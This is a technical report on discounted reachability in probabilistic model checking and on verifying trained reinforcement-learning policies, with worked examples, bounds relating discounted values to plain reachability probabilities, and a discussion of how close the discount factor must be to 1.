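# Discounted reachability in probabilistic model checking and the verification of learned policies

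## Markov decision processes, learned policies and the probability of reaching a target

Probabilistic model checking is the automated calculation of how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a stated requirement. Much of it concerns reachability, which is whether the system, starting from a given state, ever gets to one of a chosen set of states. Those states may be a goal, such as a delivery robot's destination, or a failure, such as a collision. Discounted reachability is a variant in which an arrival counts for less the later it happens. The field has traditionally studied systems such as communication protocols that lose messages and machines whose parts break. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to neural network controllers trained by trial and error, whose success rate nobody can determine by inspecting their weights.

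Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that many richer objectives, including long-run averages and requirements on the order of events, reduce to some form of reachability.

### Models, policies and chains

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state s and each action a available there, a probability distribution P(s, a, ·) over next states. The distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Brázdil and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid, where the states are the robot's positions. The action "move east" normally takes it one cell east, but with some probability a navigation fault puts it in the cell to the north instead. An MDP therefore has two kinds of uncertainty, since actions have random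 outcomes with probabilities given by the model, and the model leaves the choice of action open.

A policy π, also called a strategy, scheduler or controller, picks an action in each state. In general, its choice may depend on the whole history and may be random. For reachability in a finite MDP, however, the best possible probability is always attained by some policy that looks only at the current state and always picks the same action there. A neural-network policy usually has this simple form too. It takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs one number per action, and the system takes the action with the largest number.

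Once a policy has fixed every choice, what remains is purely probabilistic. This is the induced Markov chain, with transition probabilities

P^π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′).

If the network outputs a distribution over actions instead of a single action, the chain's transition probability from s to s′ is the average of P(s, a, s′) over that distribution. In both cases, reachability depends on the policy only through the chain. Two networks with different weights that choose the same actions induce the same chain and therefore have the same reachability probabilities.

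The hitting time T of a target set G is the number of transitions a run makes before it first visits G. It is zero if the run starts in G and infinite if the run never reaches G. The plain reachability probability from s under π is the probability that T is finite, Pr(T < ∞). The version with a deadline of k transitions, Pr(T ≤ k), grows with k and tends to the plain probability as k goes to infinity.

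Plain reachability doesn't account for what happens on the way to the goal, so a robot that hits a pedestrian and then drives on to its destination still counts as having reached it. A reach-avoid objective measures the probability of reaching the goal without first entering a forbidden set. This reduces to plain reachability if we replace every transition out of a forbidden state with a loop back to that state. A run that enters the forbidden set then stays there forever, so the probability of reaching the goal in the altered chain equals the reach-avoid probability in the original one.

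### Best policy, worst policy, this policy

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives two typical requirements for a robot: the probability of a collision must be at most 0.01, and the probability of reaching the goal without colliding on the way must be at least 0.99. Neither requirement can replace the other. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the first but fails the second.

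The same requirement can lead to three calculations that are easily confused: the largest probability of reaching G under any policy, Pmax; the smallest, Pmin; and the probability under one particular policy. Pmax is the best case if G is a goal and the worst case if G is a set of collisions. Verifying a trained policy means calculating the third probability, which always lies between Pmin and Pmax. Occasionally, the extremes are enough to verify the policy without examining it. For example, if the collision probability must be below 0.01 and Pmax is already below 0.01, every policy meets the requirement, including the trained network.

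More often, the extremes are used to judge how good a trained policy is. In Frozen Lake, a standard test problem that Gross uses, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes in it. It moves in the intended direction with probability only 0.33 and otherwise slips sideways. Pmax for reaching the goal is 0.822, so every policy would fail a requirement of 0.99, however long it was trained. A trained policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.81 is nearly optimal.

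Counting how often a policy agrees with an optimal one takes less computation than the third calculation, but is not a reliable substitute for it. In an experiment by Gross, neural networks controlled a taxi that had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. A large language model wrote the networks' weights directly, without reinforcement learning, but a model checker treats weights alike whatever their origin. In one run of the experiment, the first network chose an optimal action in 37.9% of the states and met the requirement with probability 1. After a round of corrections, the share of optimal actions rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Reachability depends on whole runs, so mistakes in states that the policy never visits have no effect, but one mistake in a state that every run passes through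 can make them all fail. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) similarly distinguishes methods that check single decisions from methods that check whole runs, and notes that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run.

### The retry chain

A small example can illustrate most of the theory. A robot arm tries to pick up a part. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, knocks the part off the table with probability 0.1, and leaves the part where it was with probability 0.6, so that the arm can try again. The chain has three states: start, goal and failed. Once the arm reaches goal or failed, it stays there.

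To arrive at exactly the k-th attempt, the arm must miss harmlessly k − 1 times and then succeed:

Pr(T = k) = 0.6^(k−1) × 0.3.

Summing over all k gives a geometric series:

Pr(T < ∞) = 0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

The probability of eventual success is 0.75, because it depends only on the ratio of success to failure, which is 0.3 to 0.1, or three to one. The probability of success within one attempt is 0.3, within two 0.48, within three 0.588, and within ten about 0.745. With probability 0.25 the part falls on the floor and T is infinite.

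There is a quicker way to the same number. Write x for the probability of success from start. After one attempt the arm has succeeded, has failed, or is back where it began, so x = 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × x, and hence x = 0.75. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its possible successors. For the best probability in an MDP it reads

x(s) = 1 if s is in G, and otherwise

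x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), summed over next states s′.

Replacing max with min gives the worst probability. For a given policy, the max drops out and the transition probabilities are those of the induced chain.

### Too many solutions

The derivation above set the value of the failed state to 0, which does not follow from the Bellman equation. The failed state only leads back to itself, so its equation is x(failed) = x(failed), which every number satisfies. If x(failed) = c, the equation for start gives x(start) = 0.75 + 0.25c, and all the equations hold. With c = 1, the solution wrongly gives every state a success probability of 1, including the failed state, where the part is already on the floor.

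The undiscounted equation can have more than one solution. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) stresses that assigning 1 to every state always solves it. The true probabilities are the least solution, the one that is smallest in every state at once. For a single fixed policy, it is simple to make the solution unique by finding the states from which the chain cannot reach the target and setting their values to 0.

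With a choice of actions the repair can fail. Give the arm a second action, wait, which leaves everything as it is. Keep the value of failed at 0. The equation for the best probability from start is now

x = max(x, 0.3 + 0.6x).

The first term stands for waiting and the second for trying. Any x that is at least 0.3 + 0.6x solves this, so every number from 0.75 to 1 is a solution. Waiting adds no chance of success, so the true answer is still 0.75, but a claim of 0.9 also passes the test. The justification for 0.9 is circular: start is worth 0.9 because one can wait, and waiting leads back to start, which is worth 0.9. The repair does not rule this out, because it only affects states that cannot reach the goal, and start can. Chatterjee and colleagues give a counterexample of the same type, where every value between ½ and 1 is a solution at one state.

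The worst probability has the same problem in reverse. The equation x = min(x, 0.3 + 0.6x) holds for every x from 0 to 0.75, but the true value is 0 because the arm can wait forever and never pick anything up.

The state start and the action wait cause the trouble. Together they form an end component, which is a set of states and a set of actions, at least one for each state, such that the actions never lead out of the set and the system can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. Loosely speaking, some policy can keep the system in an end component forever. The states need not loop directly on themselves. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, describe two states, each with an action that leads to the other, from which the maximum probability of reaching the target is 0.5. An algorithm that starts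 with an upper bound of 1 on both states cannot lower it, because each state takes its bound of 1 from the other.

Every finite MDP has end components, because under any policy a run eventually enters one and stays in it with probability 1. In the arm's MDP, goal and failed are end components too, but they are harmless because their values are fixed at 1 and 0. The harmful ones contain no target state but have a way out towards the target. Algorithms for the undiscounted problem have to detect these components and treat them separately. Multiplying by a discount factor below 1 at every step avoids this, because the equation then has only one solution.

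This is mostly reassuring for someone checking a trained policy, because a fixed policy leaves no choices and the simple repair suffices. But the repair requires knowing which states cannot reach the target. That depends on which transitions have probability exactly zero, which one can determine for certain only with the model.

### What training optimises

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a policy by letting an agent act in a real or simulated environment and collect numerical rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with later ones discounted. The policy is typically a neural network, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts its weights to increase the expected return. The designer chooses the rewards, perhaps with a reachability requirement in mind, but the requirement itself is not part of the procedure.

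In the arm example without the wait action or discounting, suppose the designer sets a reward of 10 for success, a penalty of 10 for dropping the part and a penalty of 1 per attempt. The arm succeeds with probability 0.75 and makes 2.5 attempts on average, so its expected return is 7.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A hastier controller that makes only one attempt, succeeding with probability 0.675 and dropping the part otherwise, has the same expected return, 6.75 − 3.25 − 1 = 2.5, despite being less likely to succeed. If the penalty per attempt rises to 2, the expected returns become 0 for the retrying arm and 1.5 for the hasty one, so training will favour the less reliable controller. Gross makes the general point that a penalty for collisions trades them off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability.

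More sophisticated rewards narrow this gap but do not close it. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, build a reward from a formal specification. Apart from a constant fixed by the initial state, the return of a run is a score that can be positive only if the run meets the specification, and that grows with the margin by which it does so. They prove that the probability of meeting the specification is at least the expected score divided by the highest possible score. Suppose the highest is 10. If a policy scores 10 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, which violates the specification, its average is 9 and the bound is 0.9, which is exact. If a policy always meets the specification but scores 2 each time, its average is 2 and the bound is 0.2, although the true probability is 1. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner call the bound loose in stochastic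 settings for this reason. Training favors the first policy because its average score is higher, even though it violates the specification in one run out of ten.

An average can also be a value that no actual run produces. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft whose expected cumulative reward is 7.51. Individual runs rarely come near that figure because their rewards fall into two separate clusters. And the average on a training curve is only an estimate from a limited number of runs. A controller that fails once in a thousand runs will pass all of a hundred tests about nine times in ten.

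Expected return equals the probability of reaching the target when the reward is 1 on the first arrival at the target and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The return of a run is then 1 if T is finite and 0 if it is not, so its expected value is Pr(T < ∞). RL algorithms nearly always discount, so with this reward they estimate the discounted reachability value.

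## What a discounted reachability value is

The discounted reachability value of a state s is the expected value of γ^T over the runs that start there. T is the hitting time of the target set G, γ is a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and a run that never arrives counts as 0. Written out by arrival time,

V(s) = Pr(T = 0) + γ · Pr(T = 1) + γ² · Pr(T = 2) + …

With γ = 0.9, a run that arrives after one transition contributes 0.9, one that arrives after ten contributes 0.35, and one that arrives after fifty contributes 0.005. The plain reachability probability counts each of these runs as 1, so the discounted value can't exceed it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines discounted reachability in the same way and proves that it tends to the plain probability as γ approaches 1.

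For a reach-avoid objective, a run contributes γ^T if it reaches G before entering the forbidden set, and 0 otherwise. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, call the resulting value the "discounted probability of satisfying" the objective. Turning every forbidden state into a loop, as before, makes this an ordinary discounted reachability value.

### Where the counting starts

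Under this definition, a run that starts in the target is worth 1, and a run that reaches it on the first transition is worth γ. This matches the general discounting rule in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, by De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, that a unit payoff is worth 1 today, the discount factor tomorrow and its square the day after.

Papers differ in the exponent they put on the discount factor, sometimes only because they number periods differently. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) credits an arrival at period t with the discount factor to the power t − 1. It numbers periods from 1, so an arrival at period 2 has taken one transition and is discounted once, as in this report.

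In reinforcement learning, the exponent can actually differ. Programs often attach the reward to the transition that enters the target and number transitions from 0. Reaching the target on the first transition then earns an undiscounted 1, and the expected return is the expected value of γ^(T−1). The value of every state outside the target is therefore 1/γ times what it would be with γ^T. At γ = 0.99 the difference is about 1%, enough to turn a narrow failure into a pass. Definitions in words can also be ambiguous. In Delgrange and colleagues' definition, the exponent is the length of the shortest prefix of a run that meets the objective, which is T if length means the number of transitions and T + 1 if it means the number of states.

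*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses the undiscounted value. The discount factor is then 1, and every power of 1 is 1, so it makes no difference where the exponent starts.

### The Bellman equation

From a state outside the target, the first transition costs one factor of γ and leads to some state s′, from which the run continues as if it had started there. For a fixed policy π this gives

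V(s) = 1 if s is in G, and otherwise

V(s) = γ · Σ P^π(s, s′) · V(s′), summed over next states s′.

Where the choice of action is still open, the best value satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

outside the target, and the worst value satisfies the same equation with min.

In the retry chain, the arm succeeds with probability 0.3, drops the part with probability 0.1 and otherwise tries again. Its value x at γ = 0.9 satisfies x = 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.6x) = 0.27 + 0.54x, so x = 0.27/0.46 ≈ 0.587. At γ = 0.99 the same calculation gives 0.297/0.406 ≈ 0.732. The plain probability is 0.75. (A program that leaves the first transition undiscounted would report 0.652 at γ = 0.9.)

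The discounted equation also has a unique solution in the two cases that caused trouble without discounting. The failed state leads only to itself, so its equation is now x(failed) = 0.9 · x(failed), and only 0 satisfies that. This removes the need to identify beforehand which states cannot reach the target. If the arm can also wait, the equation for its best value at start is x = max(0.9x, 0.27 + 0.54x). The value 0.9 is no longer a solution, because waiting one step reduces it to 0.81. The only solution is again 0.587.

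To prove uniqueness in general, let d be the largest gap between two solutions at any state. On the target the gap is 0. At any other state, each solution gives every action a value of γ times an average of successor values. For each action the two averages differ by at most d, so the gap is at most γd, and taking the maximum or minimum over actions cannot widen it. Hence d ≤ γd. Since γ < 1, d must be 0 and the two solutions are equal.

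### Reward on arrival, a random deadline, a leaking model

Three other descriptions yield exactly the same number, and different parts of the literature start from different ones.

If the only reward is 1 on first reaching the target, the discounted return of a run is γ^T, or 0 if the run never arrives, and its expected value is V(s). The reward must come only once. If the agent can leave the target, come back and collect the reward again, the return counts every visit and can exceed 1. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) avoids this by making the target states absorbing, so that a run can't leave them, and giving a reward of 1 − γ at every step spent there. The rewards from time T onwards add up to (1 − γ)(γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …) = γ^T, so the value is the same.

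**Arrival before a random deadline.** Suppose that before each transition a clock strikes with probability 1 − γ and ends the run. The clock takes no notice of what the system does. It lets at least k transitions happen with probability γ^k. A run that would arrive at transition k therefore gets there in time with probability γ^k, and summing over k gives

Pr(arrival by the deadline) = Σ Pr(T = k) · γ^k = V(s).

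Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, derive this for reach-avoid problems, with a deadline that equals n with probability (1 − γ)γ^n. With that distribution, an arrival exactly at the deadline must count, although they describe the event as arriving strictly before it. Excluding that case would multiply the probability by an extra factor of γ.

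This makes it easier to judge whether a particular γ is sensible. The clock allows γ/(1 − γ) transitions on average, which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. How much time that is depends on how long a transition takes. If a controller makes ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, the credit for an arrival halves about every seven seconds. If an engineer speeds the controller up to twenty decisions a second and keeps the same γ, the credit halves in half the time, although the robot's task hasn't changed. To keep the same discount per second, the engineer would have to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995.

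This kind of clock is a fair model of a fault that has the same chance of stopping the robot at every step. A battery that drains faster when the robot works harder fits it poorly, because the deadline then depends on the policy and multiplying by γ^k is no longer correct.

**Plain reachability in a modified MDP.** The clock can also be built into the MDP, which makes V(s) a plain reachability probability. The modified MDP has an extra state, lost, which leads only to itself. For every state s outside the target G and every action a, each transition probability P(s, a, s′) is multiplied by γ, and the remaining 1 − γ goes to lost. A path that first reaches G after k transitions then has γ^k times its original probability. The probability of reaching G in the modified MDP is therefore Σ γ^k · Pr(T = k), which is V(s). This holds for every policy, so the maximum and minimum values over policies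 also match.

In the modified retry chain, an attempt leads to goal with probability 0.27, to failed with 0.09, back to start with 0.54 and to lost with 0.10. The arm eventually leaves start for goal with probability 0.27/0.46 ≈ 0.587, for failed with probability 0.196 and for lost with probability 0.217. The probability for lost is the chance that the clock runs out before the arm reaches goal or failed.

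A model checker that handles only plain reachability can therefore compute a discounted value after this one change to its input. The change also removes the harmful end components. Every step now has some probability of moving to the lost state, so no policy can keep the system out of both G and the lost state forever.

### Similar quantities that give different answers

Several other measures reward early arrival or use a discount factor, and they are easily confused with the discounted reachability value. A small example shows how they differ. A courier robot has to reach a hospital ward and can take a lift or a ramp. The lift charges a fee of 0.2 at the start. It reaches the ward in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise jams permanently. If it reaches the ward, it stops there for one step, then takes the robot away permanently. The ramp takes exactly four steps and never fails,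 and the robot then stays in the ward. With γ = 0.9, the measures have the following values.

| Measure | Lift | Ramp | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reachability value | 0.72 | 0.656 | Lift |
| Probability of arrival within four steps | 0.8 | 1 | Ramp |
| Expected time to the target | infinite | 4 | Ramp |
| Discounted return: 1 on arrival, minus the fee | 0.52 | 0.656 | Ramp |
| Discounted share of time in the target | 0.072 | 0.656 | Ramp |

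**Step-bounded reachability** changes abruptly at the deadline, while the discounted value falls gradually as the target takes longer to reach. The ramp scores 0 with a deadline of three steps and 1 with a deadline of four. *More or Less True* (Jansen, 2013) also contrasts strict deadlines with discounting, which can model an impatient observer. It follows from the random clock that the discounted value is exactly an average of the step-bounded probabilities, in which the deadline k has weight (1 − γ)γ^k.

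Such an average can hide what happens at long deadlines. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues give an example with two actions that both reach the target with probability 1. Action a gives a 0.11 chance of success at every step. Action b gives a 0.5 chance on the first step and 0.1 on each later one. For every deadline of 53 steps or more, a is more likely to have reached the target. Yet b has the higher discounted value at every γ (0.663 against 0.497 at γ = 0.9), because its large lead at short deadlines always outweighs a's lead at long ones. The reversal makes little practical difference, since after 53 steps either action has missed the target in only about 0.2% of runs.

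The two measures also call for different kinds of policy. With a fixed deadline, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, so a robot may need to take more risks as time runs out. With the random clock, the chance of being cut off at each step is the same however long the robot has been travelling, so a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal.

**The expected time to the target** adds 1 for each step, whereas the discounted value multiplies by the discount factor. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) computes the expected time at a state outside the target as 1 plus the average expected time at its successors. This works when arrival is certain. In the retry chain, the equation for the failed state is x = 1 + x, which no finite number satisfies, so the expected time is infinite even though the arm usually succeeds within two or three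 attempts.

Discounted value and expected number of steps can rank routes differently even when every run arrives. For example, one route might always take 10 steps while another takes either 1 or 21, each with probability ½. The second is slower on average, at 11 steps, but at γ = 0.9 its value is 0.505, against 0.349 for the first. Arriving at step 1 instead of step 10 raises the value by more than arriving at step 21 instead of step 10 lowers it. Discounting therefore favours a variable arrival time over a fixed one with the same mean.

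**The general discounted return** equals the discounted reachability value only if there is no reward other than the one on first arrival. The lift's fee alone makes the two differ and reverses the order of the routes.

**The discounted share of time in the target** is the sum of (1 − γ)γ^t over all times t at which the system is in G. For the ramp it equals the discounted reachability value because the robot stays once it has arrived, which is also why the rewards of 1 − γ per step worked earlier. The lift visits the ward for only one step, so its share is a tenth of its discounted reachability value. For a failure such as a collision, one visit is usually all that matters, so a share of time would badly understate the danger. *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* has a separate operator for each idea in its logic. One takes the highest discounted value along a path, and the other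 averages all the values along it.

### The discounted reach-avoid value of control theory

Control engineers use nearly the same name for a value that shows whether a controller can succeed from a given state. In 2019 Fisac and others introduced a discounted value for staying safe, and Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to reaching a target safely. Their system is deterministic, so the state and the control input u fix the next state s′, and there is no probability of arrival to calculate.

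Two functions describe the task. The target margin l(s) is negative inside the target and positive outside it, for example the signed distance in metres to the target's edge. The safety margin g(s) is positive inside the failure set and negative outside it. Each possible stopping time has a value, which is the largest of the target margin at that time and all the safety margins up to then. A trajectory's score is the lowest of these values, and the controller tries to minimize it. If zero counts as success, the best score is at most zero exactly when the system can reach the target without failing first.

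Hsu and colleagues discount this score because the undiscounted equation doesn't guarantee that repeated updates converge, which Q-learning (a standard RL method) needs. Their discounted equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · max{l(s), g(s)} + γ · max{g(s), min{l(s), min over u of V(s′)}}.

They also read γ as the probability that the run continues. A run that stops before reaching the target scores 0 in discounted reachability, but here it scores its current margin, which could be 2 or 20 metres.

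For example, a robot on an empty track moves one metre per step towards the target, enters it and stops one metre inside, where l = −1. There are no obstacles, so g is a large negative number and does not affect the value. With γ = 0.9, the value is −1 at the stopping point and −0.9 at the edge of the target. Outside the target, it is −0.71 at one metre from the edge, −0.439 at two and −0.095 at three. At four metres it is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−0.095) ≈ 0.314. This is positive, so according to the test the robot cannot succeed, although it reaches the target after four steps. Its discounted reachability value from there is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656.

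Hsu and colleagues prove that the error is always on the cautious side. The system can succeed from every state with a value of zero or below, and under mild conditions the set of such states grows to the true set as γ approaches 1. They note that the earlier safety-only version lacked this guarantee.

The control-theory value is a length. Measuring the track in centimetres instead of metres changes it from −0.439 to −43.9, but the discounted reachability value at the same spot remains 0.9² = 0.81. A requirement such as "at least 0.99" therefore has no meaning for the control-theory value, where only the sign indicates success or failure.

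## What a discounted value tells us about the plain probability

Requirements such as "at least 0.99" usually refer to the plain reachability probability, whereas reinforcement learning usually estimates the discounted value. Write p for the plain probability Pr(T < ∞) from some state and V for the discounted value from the same state. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

p − V = Σ (1 − γ^k) · Pr(T = k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

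No term is negative, so V ≤ p. The difference p − V is the probability that the random clock stops a run that would otherwise have reached the target. From a state outside the target, a run that reaches it takes at least one transition, so its discounted value is at most γ. This gives the slightly stronger bound V ≤ γp.

### Goals and failures

If a delivery robot's discounted value of reaching its goal is 0.95, the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95, whatever the discount factor.

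When the target states are failures, the same inequality cannot show that p is low enough. A requirement that p be at most 0.01 needs an upper bound on p, and V is a lower bound. Suppose a patrol robot runs indefinitely and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision at every step. It will eventually collide with probability 1. Its discounted value satisfies V = γ(0.0001 + 0.9999V), which gives V ≈ 0.0098 at γ = 0.99. The robot would therefore pass a check that compared V, instead of p, with the limit of 0.01.

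Minimising V can also produce the wrong policy. Suppose one policy crashes on the first step with probability 0.05 and never afterwards, while another always crashes at step 400. At γ = 0.99 their values are 0.0495 and 0.018, so a training procedure that minimises V selects the policy that always crashes.

If every run stops at the goal or at a failure, the goal's discounted value gives an upper bound on the failure probability. A run cannot end in both, so the failure probability is at most 1 minus the probability of reaching the goal. The goal's discounted value is never greater than the probability of reaching it, so the failure probability is also at most 1 minus that value. For the retry arm at γ = 0.99, success has value 0.732 and dropping the part has value 0.244. The probability of dropping the part must therefore lie between 0.244 and 0.268, and its actual value is 0.25. This method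 does not apply to the patrol robot, which has no goal to reach.

### Bounds with a deadline

A discounted value does bound the probability of arriving by a deadline, and it does so from both sides. Every run that arrives within k transitions contributes at least γ^k, so V ≥ γ^k · Pr(T ≤ k), and

Pr(T ≤ k) ≤ V / γ^k.

This is Markov's inequality applied to γ^T. For the patrol robot at γ = 0.99, it bounds the probability of a collision in the first 100 steps by 0.0098/0.366 ≈ 0.027, while the true probability is 0.010. For horizons beyond about 460 steps, γ^k is less than V, so the bound exceeds 1 and is trivial.

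The discount factor has to suit the length of the mission. Over 1,000 steps, the patrol robot collides with probability 0.095. The bound is 0.25 with γ = 0.9991 and 0.55 with γ = 0.9999, while γ = 0.99 gives no useful bound. A low γ loosens the bound by making γ^k tiny, and a high γ loosens it by giving more weight to collisions long after the mission ends. For rare failures, γ = 1 − 1/k is close to the best choice. Even with that choice, the bound is more than twice the true probability, so an engineer who has the model should calculate Pr(T ≤ k) directly and use the inequality only when V is all that is available.

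For a goal, the useful direction is a lower bound. Runs that arrive in time contribute at most 1 each, and the rest contribute at most γ^(k+1), because they arrive at step k + 1 at the earliest. Writing q for Pr(T ≤ k), this means V ≤ q + (1 − q) · γ^(k+1), which rearranges to

Pr(T ≤ k) ≥ (V − γ^(k+1)) / (1 − γ^(k+1)).

If the discounted value V is 0.95 at γ = 0.99, the robot arrives within 10 steps with probability at least 0.52 and within 100 steps with probability at least 0.92. A high discounted value therefore also gives information about how quickly the robot arrives, which a high plain probability does not.

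### Bounds from the mean arrival time

An upper bound on p itself, with no deadline, requires some knowledge of how long arrivals take. Let m be the mean hitting time of the runs that arrive. Since γ^x is a convex function of x, the average of γ^T over those runs is at least γ raised to the average of T. This is Jensen's inequality, and multiplying by p gives

V ≥ p · γ^m, and hence p ≤ V / γ^m.

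In the retry chain, successful runs take 2.5 attempts on average. At γ = 0.99, the upper bound on p is 0.7501, and the true value is 0.75. The bound still holds if we replace m in the formula with any upper limit on m.

However, m is hardest to find where the bound is most needed. Suppose an engineer tests the patrol robot in runs of 1,000 steps and averages the times of the collisions that occur. The average is about 492, but the true mean is 10,000, because the sample excludes collisions after step 1,000. At γ = 0.9999 the robot's discounted value is 0.5. With m = 492, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.53 on the collision probability, which is actually 1.

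### When discounting reverses a ranking

The same gap between V and p can change which policy looks better. Suppose a short route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it, while a long route always reaches it in 20 steps. Their discounted values are 0.9γ and γ^20. At γ = 0.99 these are 0.891 and 0.818, so the short route has the higher value even though it fails one time in ten. The two values are equal at γ = 0.9^(1/19) ≈ 0.9945, and above that the long route has the higher value.

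How much can this cost? Let π be the policy with the highest discounted value and π* the one with the highest plain probability, p*, and let m* be the mean hitting time of the arriving runs under π*. Chaining the inequalities gives

p(π) ≥ V(π) ≥ V(π*) ≥ p* · γ^(m*).

For the two routes, this guarantees that the policy chosen at γ = 0.99 succeeds with probability at least 0.818. The loss is therefore small whenever the most reliable policy is also reasonably quick.

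No single γ is close enough to 1 for every problem. If the long route takes 200 steps, the order changes at about 0.9995, and if it takes 2,000 steps, it changes at about 0.99995. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that choosing a different reward does not solve this, even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run. In the paper's counterexample, one action either reaches the goal at once or fails for good. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the system has a small probability of reaching the goal at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward after step t is at most γ^t/(1 − γ). When the wait nearly always lasts longer than t steps, the waiting state is therefore worth hardly more than failing, and the risky action earns more.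 So for any reward and discount factor fixed before the transition probabilities are known, there is an MDP in which the best discounted policy is not the most reliable one.

### The limit as γ tends to 1

For any one finite MDP, however, a large enough γ does work. Consider a fixed policy that picks its action from the current state alone. Since 1 − γ^k ≤ k(1 − γ), the formula for the difference gives

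p − V ≤ (1 − γ) · Σ k · Pr(T = k) = (1 − γ) · p · m.

V therefore tends to p as long as m is finite, and m is always finite in a finite chain. If the chain has n states, a run from any state that can reach the target has a positive probability of reaching it within n transitions. Let c be the smallest of these probabilities. In each block of n transitions, at least a share c of the runs that could still arrive do arrive. The share of runs that could still arrive therefore shrinks geometrically, so the mean is finite.

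A finite MDP has only finitely many policies of this kind, and one of them attains the best discounted value and one the best plain probability. The best discounted value therefore tends to the best plain probability too. To find a threshold for the policies themselves, let δ be the smallest non-zero difference between the plain probabilities of two policies from the same state, and let M be the largest value of p · m over all policies and states. If (1 − γ) · M < δ, a policy π that is optimal for the discounted value satisfies

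p(π) ≥ V(π) ≥ V(π*) ≥ p* − (1 − γ) · M > p* − δ.

No policy has a probability strictly between p* − δ and p*, so π must attain p* whenever γ is above 1 − δ/M. For the two routes, δ is 0.1 and M is 20, which puts this bound at 0.995, only slightly above the exact threshold of 0.9945.

Above the threshold, discounting also breaks ties in favour of faster policies. Near γ = 1 the value is approximately p − (1 − γ) · p · m, so among policies that are equally likely to arrive, the one with the lowest mean hitting time m has the highest value. For the arm that can wait, waiting and trying tie at 0.75 without discounting. At γ = 0.99 the value of waiting is 0.724 and the value of trying is 0.732, so a program can no longer return a policy that waits for ever.

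A policy for an MDP is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Earlier literature often confused this with the threshold above which one given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. The second threshold can be lower, because at some higher γ another policy may tie with the given one without being Blackwell optimal, and an algorithm run at that γ could return it. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends such thresholds to two-player games, using the MDPs that result from fixing one player's policy.

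### How close to 1 is close enough

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin until it gets ten heads in a row. It succeeds with probability 1, after 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 tosses on average. Write a for γ/2. The agent either tosses ten heads straight away or gets its first tail at some toss j ≤ 10 and starts again, so

V = a^10 + V · (a + a² + … + a^10).

At γ = 0.99 this gives V ≈ 0.043. An agent that maximises the discounted value would give up this certain success for a one-step gamble with a 5% chance of succeeding, because the gamble's discounted value is higher, at 0.0495. The table compares the coin game with the two routes.

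| γ | Short route | Long route | Ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.818 | 0.043 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.980 | 0.326 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.830 |
| 0.99999 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Plain probability | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The coin game's discounted value exceeds the short route's only when γ is above about 0.99995. The game also shows how loose the bound from the mean arrival time can be. At γ = 0.99, the bound γ^m is about one billionth, but V is 0.043, because the few runs that finish early contribute most of the value.

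In principle, one could calculate a safe γ from a lower limit on δ. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, prove such a limit for MDPs with rational probabilities. Two policies that each choose one fixed action per state either have the same plain probabilities everywhere or differ by at least

(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest common denominator that the probabilities of any one state and action require. With ten states, two actions and fair coins, this is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). Ordinary double-precision arithmetic would round a discount factor that close to 1 to exactly 1.

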